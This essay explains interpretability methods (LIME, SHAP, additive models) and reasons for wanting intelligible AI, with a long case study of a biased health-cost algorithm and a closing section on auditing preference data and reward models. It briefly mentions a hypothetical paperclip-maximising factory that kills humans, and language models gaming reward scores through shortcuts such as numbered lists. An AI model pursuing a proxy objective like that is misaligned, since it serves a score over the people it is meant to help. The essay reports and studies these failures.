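# Why an AI system may need to be intelligible: six reasons and the explanations they call for

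## What makes a system intelligible, and the list of reasons for wanting it

An AI system is intelligible to the degree that a person can understand its behaviour well enough to predict and correct it. Many researchers call this property interpretability and the work of providing it explainable AI. The subject belongs mostly to machine learning, where the rules that turn inputs into outputs come from a training procedure that fits them to examples, not from a programmer. The result may be a very long list of numbers with no evident meaning.

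Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It gets 94% of unseen messages right, but it relies on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. Someone who knew only its accuracy would probably have put it to use. Nobody can read the model directly, because it is a support vector machine with a non-linear kernel. It scores a message by its similarity to many stored training messages, so no word has a fixed weight that a person could look up.

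### Simulating a model and asking "what if"

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a strict standard for intelligibility called simulatability. A model meets it if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefer to call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. A feature is a property of the input that the model uses, such as an applicant's income or the presence of a word.

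A toy example shows how the two standards are related. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the formula

score = 40 + 2 × income − 3 × late payments

with income in thousands. An applicant with an income of 30 and one late payment scores 97. Anyone who knows the whole formula can simulate it, and can therefore answer any "what if" question by computing the score before and after the change and subtracting. With a second late payment the score is 94, so the change costs three points. Now take a clerk who knows only that each late payment costs three points. The clerk cannot compute anybody's score, having neither the constant nor the weight on income. Yet the clerk can say what one more late payment would do to any applicant at all, because the constant and the income term cancel in the subtraction. Whoever can simulate a model can answer "what if" questions about it, and the clerk is a counterexample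 to the converse.

Weld and Bansal consider a more realistic case, a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative by adding up evidence from thousands of words. No one could run it in their head, but a reader can tell from the weight on a single word how the total would have changed if the writer had left that word out.

The clerk's method works only because the formula is a simple sum. If late payments lowered the score more for applicants on low incomes, the clerk would also need to know the applicant's income. To say whether a refused applicant would have got the loan with three more points, the clerk also needs the score and the cutoff.

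Lipton adds two cautions about simple models. First, a linear model with very many features, or a deep decision tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Second, a weight describes the model, but it is easy to mistake for a description of the world. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

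Both standards can be turned into experiments. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes forward simulation, in which a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also receives the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. This reverses the clerk's task, because the person has to find the change, which is probably harder than predicting the effect of a change that someone else has named.

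### What an explanation is about

An explanation is information that a person receives about why a system produced an output, or about how it behaves in general. Someone who asks why a system produced an output usually has an alternative in mind, called the foil, and the right answer depends on it. Weld and Bansal, drawing on Tim Miller's review of the psychology of explanation, use the example of an image classifier that labels a photograph "indigo bunting". The blue colour is a good explanation of why it did not choose another bird, such as a chickadee, but explaining why it did not choose a pair of denim trousers requires pointing to the wings and beak instead. A system with only two possible outputs has only one possible foil, which is why much early work on explanation could ignore the matter.

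Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as a refused loan, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that a person who wants a justification for one decision needs a local explanation, while someone looking for bias or scientific understanding needs a global one. Local explanations can't reliably be combined into a global one, because a feature that matters a great deal for one applicant may hardly matter across the population.

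An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually drove the output. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish two sources of error. A model may capture the data badly, which is a failure of predictive accuracy, or an account of the model may misdescribe what the model has learned, which is a failure of descriptive accuracy. Faithfulness is descriptive accuracy. When an explanation looks absurd, the reader cannot tell from the explanation alone whether the model learned something absurd or the explanation method misdescribed a sensible model. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful is perhaps worse. Lipton mentions a system in which one model chose actions in a game and a second model, trained to reproduce explanations that human players had given, produced sentences about the strategy. Those sentences could be entirely plausible and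 have nothing to do with how the first model chose.

### Two routes to intelligibility

One way to avoid unfaithful explanations is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. The lender's formula is one, but straight-line formulas are often inaccurate, and the usual improvement is the generalised additive model, which replaces each weight with a curve. Weld and Bansal give the version with pairwise terms:

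y = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the output, β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much the feature xⱼ adds at each of its values. The terms fᵢⱼ cover pairs of features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Without the pairwise terms, a doctor who wants to know how the output would change if the same patient were 80 instead of 60 reads two heights off the age curve and subtracts, as the clerk did. If there is a pairwise term for age and cancer, the doctor must also know whether the patient has cancer and consult a two-way grid.

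Such models can match neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees) when the features are moderate in number and mean something to a person. But the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 190 with twenty features to 4,950 with a hundred, and nobody will inspect that many grids. For images, sound and free text, where the features run into the millions, additive models did much worse than neural networks when Weld and Bansal wrote. Murdoch and colleagues therefore recommend building interpretability into the model if the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and otherwise analysing a complex model afterwards.

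The second route is to analyse the system afterwards. A post-hoc explanation is a simpler account of a model that no one can read directly. It lets engineers keep whichever model performs best, but it necessarily differs from the model it describes.

The method that exposed the newsgroup classifier is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It needs no access to the model's interior, only the ability to feed in inputs and collect outputs. Given a message to explain, LIME treats each word as a switch that is on. It makes a large number of altered copies, each time drawing at random how many words to keep and which ones. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the result. It then gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original message, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance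 and σ fixes how quickly the weight falls off. Finally it looks for a linear model g that comes as near as possible to the recorded outputs, which means making this sum small:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]²

In the sum, f(z) is the classifier's output for a copy, g(z′) is the linear model's output for the same pattern of switches, and π(z) is the closeness weight. The number of words in the linear model is capped, so the user sees only a handful, each with a weight. For images, each switch stands for a patch of similar pixels, which LIME greys out instead of deleting.

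That handful included "Posting" for the newsgroup classifier because the word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task is called a shortcut.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain the label, because every patch has the tint. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, no linear explanation will be faithful to it. A user can check for the second problem by measuring how closely the linear model's predictions match the original model's on the altered copies of the input.

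LIME is a feature attribution method, which means it gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. Another is SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. A SHAP value is the change in the model's expected output when one learns the value of a feature, averaged over all the orders in which one could learn the features. Suppose a more complicated lending model gives an applicant a score of 80. The average score is 50 among all applicants, 60 among those with this applicant's income, and 50 among those with this applicant's record of late payments. If we learn the income first, the expected score rises from 50 to 60, and then to 80 when we learn the payment record, so income gets 10 points and the record gets 20. If we learn the record first, the expected score stays at 50, and then rises to 80 when we learn the income, so the record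 gets 0 points and income gets 30. Averaged over the two orders, income gets 20 points and the record gets 10, which add up to the 30-point difference between this applicant's score and the average.

For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the features in S. The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only this one meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the output. A missing feature must get nothing. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before whatever the other inputs are, its credit must not fall. They also showed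 that LIME's own procedure yields SHAP values if one replaces its closeness weights with a particular formula. The number of sets S doubles with every added feature, so in practice software has to approximate.

These numbers do not automatically make a system intelligible in Weld and Bansal's sense. SHAP compares the applicant with a typical applicant, while the clerk's question compares the applicant with a slightly different version of the same person. In the lender's first formula, if the features are independent, the SHAP value for late payments is −3 × (the applicant's number − the average number). For an applicant with one late payment, where the average is two, the value is +3, even though one more late payment would lower the score.

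A careful user could undo the confusion in a linear formula. For richer models, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that there is in general no way to undo it. The theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose credits sum to the gap between an output and a baseline and which treats features separately when they do not interact. These credits depend on the model's behaviour across the baseline data, much of which is far from the input being explained. Two models can therefore have identical credits even though one model's output rises as the feature increases and the other's falls. A user who has only the credits can do no better than guess which model they have. This worst-case result does not make every SHAP chart misleading, although the paper also reports failures on eight standard datasets. As a remedy, the paper recommends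 simply changing the feature, running the model again, and repeating.

The attribution methods also give conflicting results. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a chart of credits means little unless its maker states the baseline and what counts as the absence of a feature. They also warn against reading an attribution as a causal effect.

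### Weld and Bansal's seven reasons

Making a system intelligible takes considerable effort. Weld and Bansal give seven reasons for doing it, starting with the technical ones.

1. The system may have the wrong objective. Even a perfect score is not enough if the quantity the system optimises leaves out part of what people want. A hiring system, for instance, ought to serve productivity, ethics and legality at once.
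2. The system may use inadequate features. A learning algorithm extracts all the signal it can from the features it has, including signal that belongs to correlated features it lacks, which is how one hospital model came to treat asthma as protection against death from pneumonia.
3. The data may drift. The inputs a system meets in use can differ from its training data, and using the system can itself alter them, as happens when senders of spam adapt to a filter.
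4. Users may want control. People who understand why a news feed showed them something unwelcome can give it better instructions.
5. Users may not accept an output without a reason. A patient who hears that a kidney must come out will ask why, even if the answer is partly over the patient's head.
6. People may want to learn from the system.
7. The law may demand an explanation, whether under European data protection rules or in a dispute over who is liable for an accident.

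Unlike the rest, the sixth reason for wanting a system to be intelligible is to learn from it. In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented a program for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook. The program had worked out the right move for every possible position and stored the moves in a table. International Masters played the side with the queen and, after many attempts, could not win. They wanted to know the strategy behind the program's bizarre defence, but the only answer was "It's in the table." *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinvasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) takes the story from the computer scientist Donald Michie, who went on to imagine two supervisors watching an automated factory or a defence system make an equally strange move. The supervisors must decide whether the machine has broken down, whereas the chess masters knew that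 the table was right and wanted to know what they could learn from it.

Forty-six years later, chess players got a better answer. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. They searched its internal state for directions that correspond to a plan over several moves, and kept those that carried information absent from human games and that another program could learn from. They then chose positions that involved each idea and gave them as puzzles to four top grandmasters. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four found its choices in such positions more often than before. In one puzzle, most strong players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook on the king's side, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other wing. The study had only four players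 and measured success by agreement with AlphaZero, but it is still evidence that a person can learn something new from a system's internal state. This reason for wanting intelligibility concerns learning from a system whose quality is not in doubt. The other reasons concern whether to rely on a system, how to correct it, or what its operators owe to the people it affects, and an explanation can serve those purposes without teaching anyone anything new about the subject.

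### Incomplete problem statements

Doshi-Velez and Kim try to define when a system needs to explain its outputs. Many systems have long worked without explanations, including machines that sort letters by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance systems. They argue that a system needs no explanation if bad outputs have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well and tested the system so thoroughly in real use that they trust it despite its imperfections. In all other cases, they argue, explanations are needed because the problem statement is incomplete, meaning that something people care about is missing from both what the system optimises and what its testers measure.

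Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in even a very uncertain estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, but no one can quantify a consideration that is missing from the problem as stated. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (Burkart and Huber, 2020) illustrates the contrast with a tool that rates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. People want the tool to be fair but cannot fully define fairness, whereas they can define what it means for two aeroplanes not to collide.

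The reasoning is roughly that if developers could express everything they wanted as a measurable criterion, they could test the system against it and would not need an explanation to decide whether to use it. They cannot test for what they cannot express, but a person who sees the grounds for an output may still recognise that something is missing, just as one can recognise an unfair question without having a definition of fairness. Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations of this kind: the search for scientific knowledge, safety when no one can list every way the system could fail, ethics, objectives that stand in for the real goal, and trade-offs between competing goals.

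I think — or rather, a reader might fairly think —

 that this argument establishes less than it seems to. It shows that a measurement can miss something. It does not show that an explanation will reveal what the measurement missed, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations only one of the ways to make such gaps visible. Lipton points to another, which is to write better objectives and better measures. The exemption for well-tested systems is also less tidy than the collision example suggests, since what earns it is a long record of use, and a new system has no such record. Nor does incompleteness account for every reason on Weld and Bansal's list. A patient may want to know why, and a court may insist on knowing, even where the problem statement leaves nothing out.

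Lipton had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. He wrote that people demand interpretability when the formal objective of training does not match the real consequences of using the model. He found five motives in the literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. Transferability is close to Weld and Bansal's worry about drift. Causality and informativeness mostly fall under learning from the system, as when a model's associations suggest a hypothesis that scientists can test. Fairness falls partly under the wrong objective and partly under the law. Lipton adds that the person affected must have some way to contest the reasons and get the decision changed, a requirement Weld and Bansal do not spell out. User control has no clear place on his list, but Burkart and Huber add something like it, which they call making adjustments, when they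 extend his five.

His treatment of trust is the sharpest part of the comparison. If trust is confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model has earned it and an explanation serves no purpose. If trust is a feeling of ease, an explanation may produce the feeling without giving any ground for it. What remains is confidence that the model will do well by the real objectives, in the conditions where people will use it. An explanation can bear on that, but only if something further happens between the explanation and the decision to rely on the system. The full argument has four steps:

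1. The system has a fault, or someone has a need that its outputs alone do not meet.
2. An explanation would show the fault or meet the need.
3. A person who received the explanation would notice.
4. That person could act on it.

The newsgroup classifier passes every step. It had learned a shortcut, LIME showed the word "Posting", anyone who knew what the messages were about could see that the word was irrelevant, and the developers could remove the headers and retrain. Each step can also fail separately. A positive SHAP value for late payments fails at the second step if the applicant wants to know whether to pay on time. A reader who mistook "Posting" for a theological term would fail at the third, and an applicant who understands a refusal but has no means of appeal fails at the fourth. Even the successful repair was incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues found that, with the headers gone,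 the classifier picked up the names of people who posted often, and someone had to notice that too.

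## The system may pursue the wrong objective

A system's objective is the quantity that its developers train or build it to optimise. The objective is wrong if a system could satisfy it perfectly and still fail to do what people wanted. Weld and Bansal mention the familiar example of an automated factory that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and kills humans because they use resources it needs. Judged only by its paperclip count, the factory would appear to be working very well. Weld and Bansal concede that the example may be fanciful, but ordinary systems can fail in the same way.

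An accuracy score measures how closely a system's outputs match its objective, so it can't show that the objective is wrong. A better test is to imagine that the system has a perfect score and ask whether the people who wanted the system would be satisfied.

### Three sources of a wrong objective

One source is a metric that leaves out something that matters, such as fairness in a tool that predicts reoffending.

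A model learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the label. The label may also be a proxy, which is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want to know. For example, a court wants to know who will commit another crime, but its records show only who was arrested.

Finally, a system may learn a goal other than the one its developers trained it on. This can happen even with correct labels, if two rules give the same answers on all the training examples. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes such a case, using images of five by five pixels. In one class of images, the four corners were the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row were all different colours. In the other class, neither was true. A neural network could sort the images perfectly by looking only at the corners or only at the top row. It learned the corner rule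 every time it was trained from a new random start. Developers who wanted the top-row rule could not have discovered the problem by testing the network on more images of the same kind. It is a stretch to say that such a small classifier has a goal, but a more capable system could go wrong in the same way. The newsgroup classifier, with its shortcut "Posting", is a less artificial example.

These problems differ from ordinary prediction error, which is a gap between the output and the label that more data or a better model will usually shrink. An incomplete metric or a proxy label is still a problem when that gap is zero. With a wrongly learned goal, the gap may be zero on familiar data and appear only when the learned rule and the intended rule give different outputs.

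A missing feature is a different fault, which the developers can repair by adding the input that the model lacks. If the label is a proxy, a new input only helps the model to predict the wrong quantity more precisely. Some faults can be described either way. The hospital model that treated asthma as protection against death lacked a record of the patients' treatment, but one could also say that it had the wrong label, since it learned to predict who died after treatment and the doctors wanted to know who was in danger before treatment.

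### A perfect prediction of the wrong quantity

Suppose a model perfectly predicts every patient's health costs for the coming year. Patients in group A cost $2,000 per chronic condition. Patients in group B get less care for the same illnesses and cost $1,400 per condition. A programme that gives very sick people extra help admits anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000.

A patient in group A needs more than 8,000 / 2,000 = 4 conditions to qualify, so at least five. A patient in group B needs more than 8,000 / 1,400 ≈ 5.7, so at least six. With five conditions, a patient in group A has a predicted cost of $10,000 and qualifies, while a patient in group B has a predicted cost of $7,000 and does not.

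Checking the model's predictions against actual costs will reveal no error, because the model is perfectly accurate in both groups. It is also calibrated in both, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. Every patient with a predicted cost of $14,000 does cost $14,000, but these patients have seven conditions in group A and ten in group B.

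A less accurate model would be fairer here. Suppose the two groups are equally large and equally ill, and the model's only input is the number of conditions a patient has. Its best estimate of cost is then the average, $1,700 per condition, which is wrong by $300 per condition for every patient. But it predicts $6,800 for four conditions and $8,500 for five, so the programme admits patients with five or more conditions from both groups.

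### The care-management algorithm

The illustration simplifies a real case that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Industry estimates suggest that such tools score about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained one tool's scores for patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software uses a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors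 to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers compared each score with the patient's later costs and health. The score was fairly well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The researchers measured health by counting active chronic conditions, and at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, which explains why patients with the same score could have similar costs but different health.

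A count of conditions from medical records is itself a proxy for health, and patients who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed illnesses. But physical measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

The paper's best-known figure comes from a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. No new label would raise it quite that much, because the simulation uses each patient's actual health, which a model has to predict. A more realistic estimate comes from three models that the researchers trained identically except for the label. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th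 percentile of each model's predictions.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models do reasonably well on the outcomes they were not built for, so a developer could have defended choosing any of them. Yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

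The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with one that combined health and cost, while keeping the inputs and training process the same, reduced the excess to 7,758.

Adding features would not have made up for using the wrong label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, trained two models to predict future cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One model used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic information. At every programme size, the smaller model enrolled more patients who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. It also enrolled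 more Black patients.

They also prove a condition under which leaving a feature out helps. Let Y be the outcome people care about, Y′ the proxy, Z the feature in doubt and X the other features. Suppose the model's prediction of Y′ is linear in Z for any given X. Then leaving Z out never increases the average squared error in predicting Y if

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = − sign Cov(Y′, Z | X)

In words, this means that among people who are alike in every other feature, those with more of Z have more of the proxy and less of the true outcome, or the reverse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person will probably also commit fewer offences in future,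 but is still more likely to be arrested. Counting the neighbourhood against this person therefore makes a model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise, extra features help as usual.

Developers can estimate the right-hand side of the condition from their data. They usually can't estimate the left-hand side, because it involves the outcome that nobody recorded, so they need to know something about how the proxy came about.

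Researchers still build cost predictors with fairness in mind. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims for predictions that are more accurate and equitable across patient groups, especially patients with high needs. Such predictions may be useful for budgeting, but as the perfect model for groups A and B shows, equal accuracy isn't enough if hospitals use them to decide who gets extra care.

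### What exposed the fault

Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the model's scores with health records, not by explaining the model. They found that patients with the same score were not equally ill, and traced the difference to the label. Knowing the label was still important for diagnosing and repairing the fault. They point out that researchers without access to a system's training data and objective can usually only guess why a disparity arises.

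A later audit of the synthetic data needed even less access. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the cost-based score into a prediction of chronic illness. They grouped the records of patients who were similar in the features that predict illness, then compared predicted with actual illness in each group. They detected no error overall, but the score predicted too little illness for the third of records belonging to the sickest patients and too much for the rest. Black patients were concentrated in that third, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it. The method needs no access to a model's internals, but it does need a record of illness. Modenesi and colleagues note that an audit against costs alone could not have detected the problem.

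### The argument from wrong objectives to explanation

If a comparison of outcomes found the fault, what would an explanation add? The argument for explanation is roughly as follows.

1. Some systems pursue an objective that differs from their purpose.
2. Scores that measure success at that objective cannot reveal the difference.
3. An explanation can reveal what the system is optimising.
4. Someone who knows the purpose will notice that the two differ.
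5. That person can get the objective changed.

The hospital case supports the first premise and, to a lesser degree, the fifth. The manufacturer was willing to experiment with a new label, though Obermeyer and colleagues warn that other developers may not be. The second premise is true, but success at something else can still be measured, which is how the researchers found the fault. Explanation therefore matters most when nobody has recorded anything closer to the system's purpose than the label.

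The third premise is much weaker if the explanation is a list of features. Such a list shows how a system pursues its objective, which may be wrong even if the system pursues it sensibly. Suppose the hospital had run SHAP on the care-management score. Past costs and diagnoses would probably have ranked near the top, and this would not have surprised a doctor, since people who needed expensive care last year are often still ill. A model that predicted illness might produce a similar list. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) make the same objection about this algorithm in *Beyond Model Interpretability*. They expect an explanation of the model to highlight the cost feature without exposing the racial bias. They did not test this, but it is plausible.

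Their remedy is a "socio-structural explanation", which describes how institutions and social conditions shaped the data. Here it would explain why Black patients receive less care for the same illnesses. Readers need to know this, but nobody can learn it from the model. I think this proposal supports the objection, because it means the reader has to supply the standard for judging the objective.

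The fourth premise also looks doubtful in this case. The use of cost was well known in the industry. The Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Developers went on using the cost label even though both facts were available.

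One reason may be that cost was not obviously the wrong objective. Care-management programmes exist partly to save money, and it is reasonable to think that the patients with the highest future costs have the most to gain. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that the programmes work mainly by preventing sudden deterioration, and that they increase some spending, such as on primary care. This is a disagreement about what the programmes are for, and inspecting the model could not settle it.

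### Right for the right reasons

Weld and Bansal answer that intelligibility lets users determine whether a system is "right for the right reasons". Ross and colleagues, whose paper has this phrase as its title, apply it to a model if the rules it has learned generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem. Under this definition, the standard does come from outside the model. The reply to the objection is that an explanation shows experts what the model uses, so that they can judge it by that standard and object to it.

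Ross and colleagues made such objections part of training. Their explanations are input gradients, which measure how much the output would change if one input value changed very slightly. An expert marks the inputs that ought not to matter, and the training procedure then makes this quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ [ Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ ]² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

The first term is large when the predicted probabilities ŷ are far from the labels y. In the second term, Aₙd is 1 if the expert has marked input d of example n as irrelevant, and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes the model for being sensitive to the marked inputs. The third term keeps the model's parameters θ small, and the two λs set the terms' relative weights.

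When they marked the corners of the tiny images as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-row rule. They had to mark about 1,000 images, or only 50 if every batch of training data included some marked images. They also tried the method on handwritten digits, adding a grey patch to each image. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's accuracy was 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Both LIME and the gradients showed that it was using the patch. Penalizing the network for using the patch raised its test accuracy to 96%, the same as a network trained on ordinary digits.

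If no expert can mark in advance which inputs the model should ignore, one option is to train a series of models, penalizing each new model for relying on the inputs that mattered most to the earlier ones. An expert then picks the model with the best reasons for its predictions.

These results help when the labels are right but the system has learned the wrong rule. A picture labelled as a seven really was a seven, and only the network's way of recognising it was in question. The results help less with a proxy label, because the first term of the formula still rewards the model for matching the proxy. An expert who distrusted past costs could mark them as irrelevant, and the smaller model that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained suggests that this might help, but the model would still be predicting cost. Ross and colleagues also planted the grey patches themselves, so they knew which reason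 was wrong. Their experiments show that an expert's objection can correct a model, but not whether an expert would think of the objection without already knowing about the flaw.

### The explanation this reason calls for

An explanation of a single decision is unlikely to expose a wrong objective. For the patient in group B with five conditions, a faithful local explanation of the refusal is that the predicted cost is $7,000 and the programme requires more than $8,000. A reader could not tell from this that a patient in group A with the same number of conditions would get in.

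Having the hospital's doctors review patients one at a time did not help much either. They received information from the records of the patients referred to them, but only 19.2% of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and that choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

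To find a wrong objective, people need a global explanation of what the system is optimising. For a proxy label, the explanation should state what the label records, what the score decides, and whether people with equal scores are equally in need. If the doubt is about what the system has learned, the explanation should also describe the rule the system follows across all inputs. The reader has to know the system's purpose, because someone who doesn't know why hospitals run care programmes could read "predicts next year's spending" and see no problem. That description is short and clear, but an objective is much harder to describe when the label is a person's choice between two answers, as in the preference data developers use to build reward models for language models.

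## Finding wrong objectives in preference data, reward models and trained language models

Developers rely on human choices to train language models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, which is usually a language model that outputs a single score for an answer instead of text. They then train a second language model to write answers that score highly.

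The usual way to fit a reward model to the choices is to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss. For each pair of answers it is

L = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the chosen answer, y⁻ the rejected one and r the score. The function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a difference between scores into a probability. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

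The reward model's loss depends on which answer the annotator chose, not on why. Suppose annotators pick the answer with a numbered list in 70% of pairs that are otherwise alike. The loss is then smallest when a list adds log(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85 points to an answer's score, whether the annotators understood lists better or found them quicker to skim. A language model trained to increase this score can gain those 0.85 points on every prompt by using a list, so it may end up using lists nearly all the time, even though annotators rejected them in 30% of those pairs.

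A wrong objective can therefore enter at three points. Annotators may choose answers for reasons the developers would not endorse. The reward model may learn a shortcut that happens to predict their choices. The language model may learn a rule that gets high scores but is not the one the developers intended.

### Patterns in the choices

Patterns across thousands of pairs of answers are hard to see by reading the pairs one at a time. One approach is to have a language model guess the annotators' rules and then check the guesses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses a training method called constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (the constitution) and a language model judges answers by it. The inverse method starts from the judgements and searches for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many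 of those judgements as possible.

The procedure begins by showing a language model one pair of answers at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and asking for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups near-duplicate principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to each pair, and either votes for one answer or calls the principle irrelevant. The final list contains the principles whose correct votes most exceed their incorrect ones, leaving out any that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs.

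The checking was essential. In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, so that the worse answer counted as the better. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed choices when asked just to pick the best answer. When given principles drawn from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the reversed choices it had not seen. Without the checking steps, agreement was no better than chance, which suggests that a language model's first guess at why somebody preferred an answer is unreliable.

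Findeis and colleagues also looked for biases in about 13,000 human choices. Picking the answer that was "overly lengthy" matched 57% of the choices on Chatbot Arena, a website (later renamed LMArena) where visitors compare answers from two models and vote. It matched 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial topics. Among the minority of pairs where the principle applied, picking the answer with a numbered list matched about 73% of the AlpacaEval choices and 72% of the PRISM choices. This doesn't prove that annotators like padding, since a longer answer may also contain more information. They acknowledge that several different constitutions may fit the same choices equally well.

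*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) first uses a statistical procedure to find the ways in which paired answers differ, and only then uses a language model to name them.

The first step is to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and to subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. The difference contains what distinguishes the two answers, but nobody can read it. The researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rebuilds its input from a few reusable parts:

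e_A − e_B ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

Each d is a fixed direction that the network learns from the whole dataset, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present in this pair. The network is limited to an average of four of the 32 directions per pair, which encourages each direction to capture one recurring kind of difference, such as the use of emojis. A z is positive when answer A has more of the feature and negative when B has more.

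In the second step, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes in plain words what separates the answers. A description may be wrong, so another language model uses it to judge 300 more pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if those judgements correlate with the values of z. On average, they keep about 20 of the 32 features.

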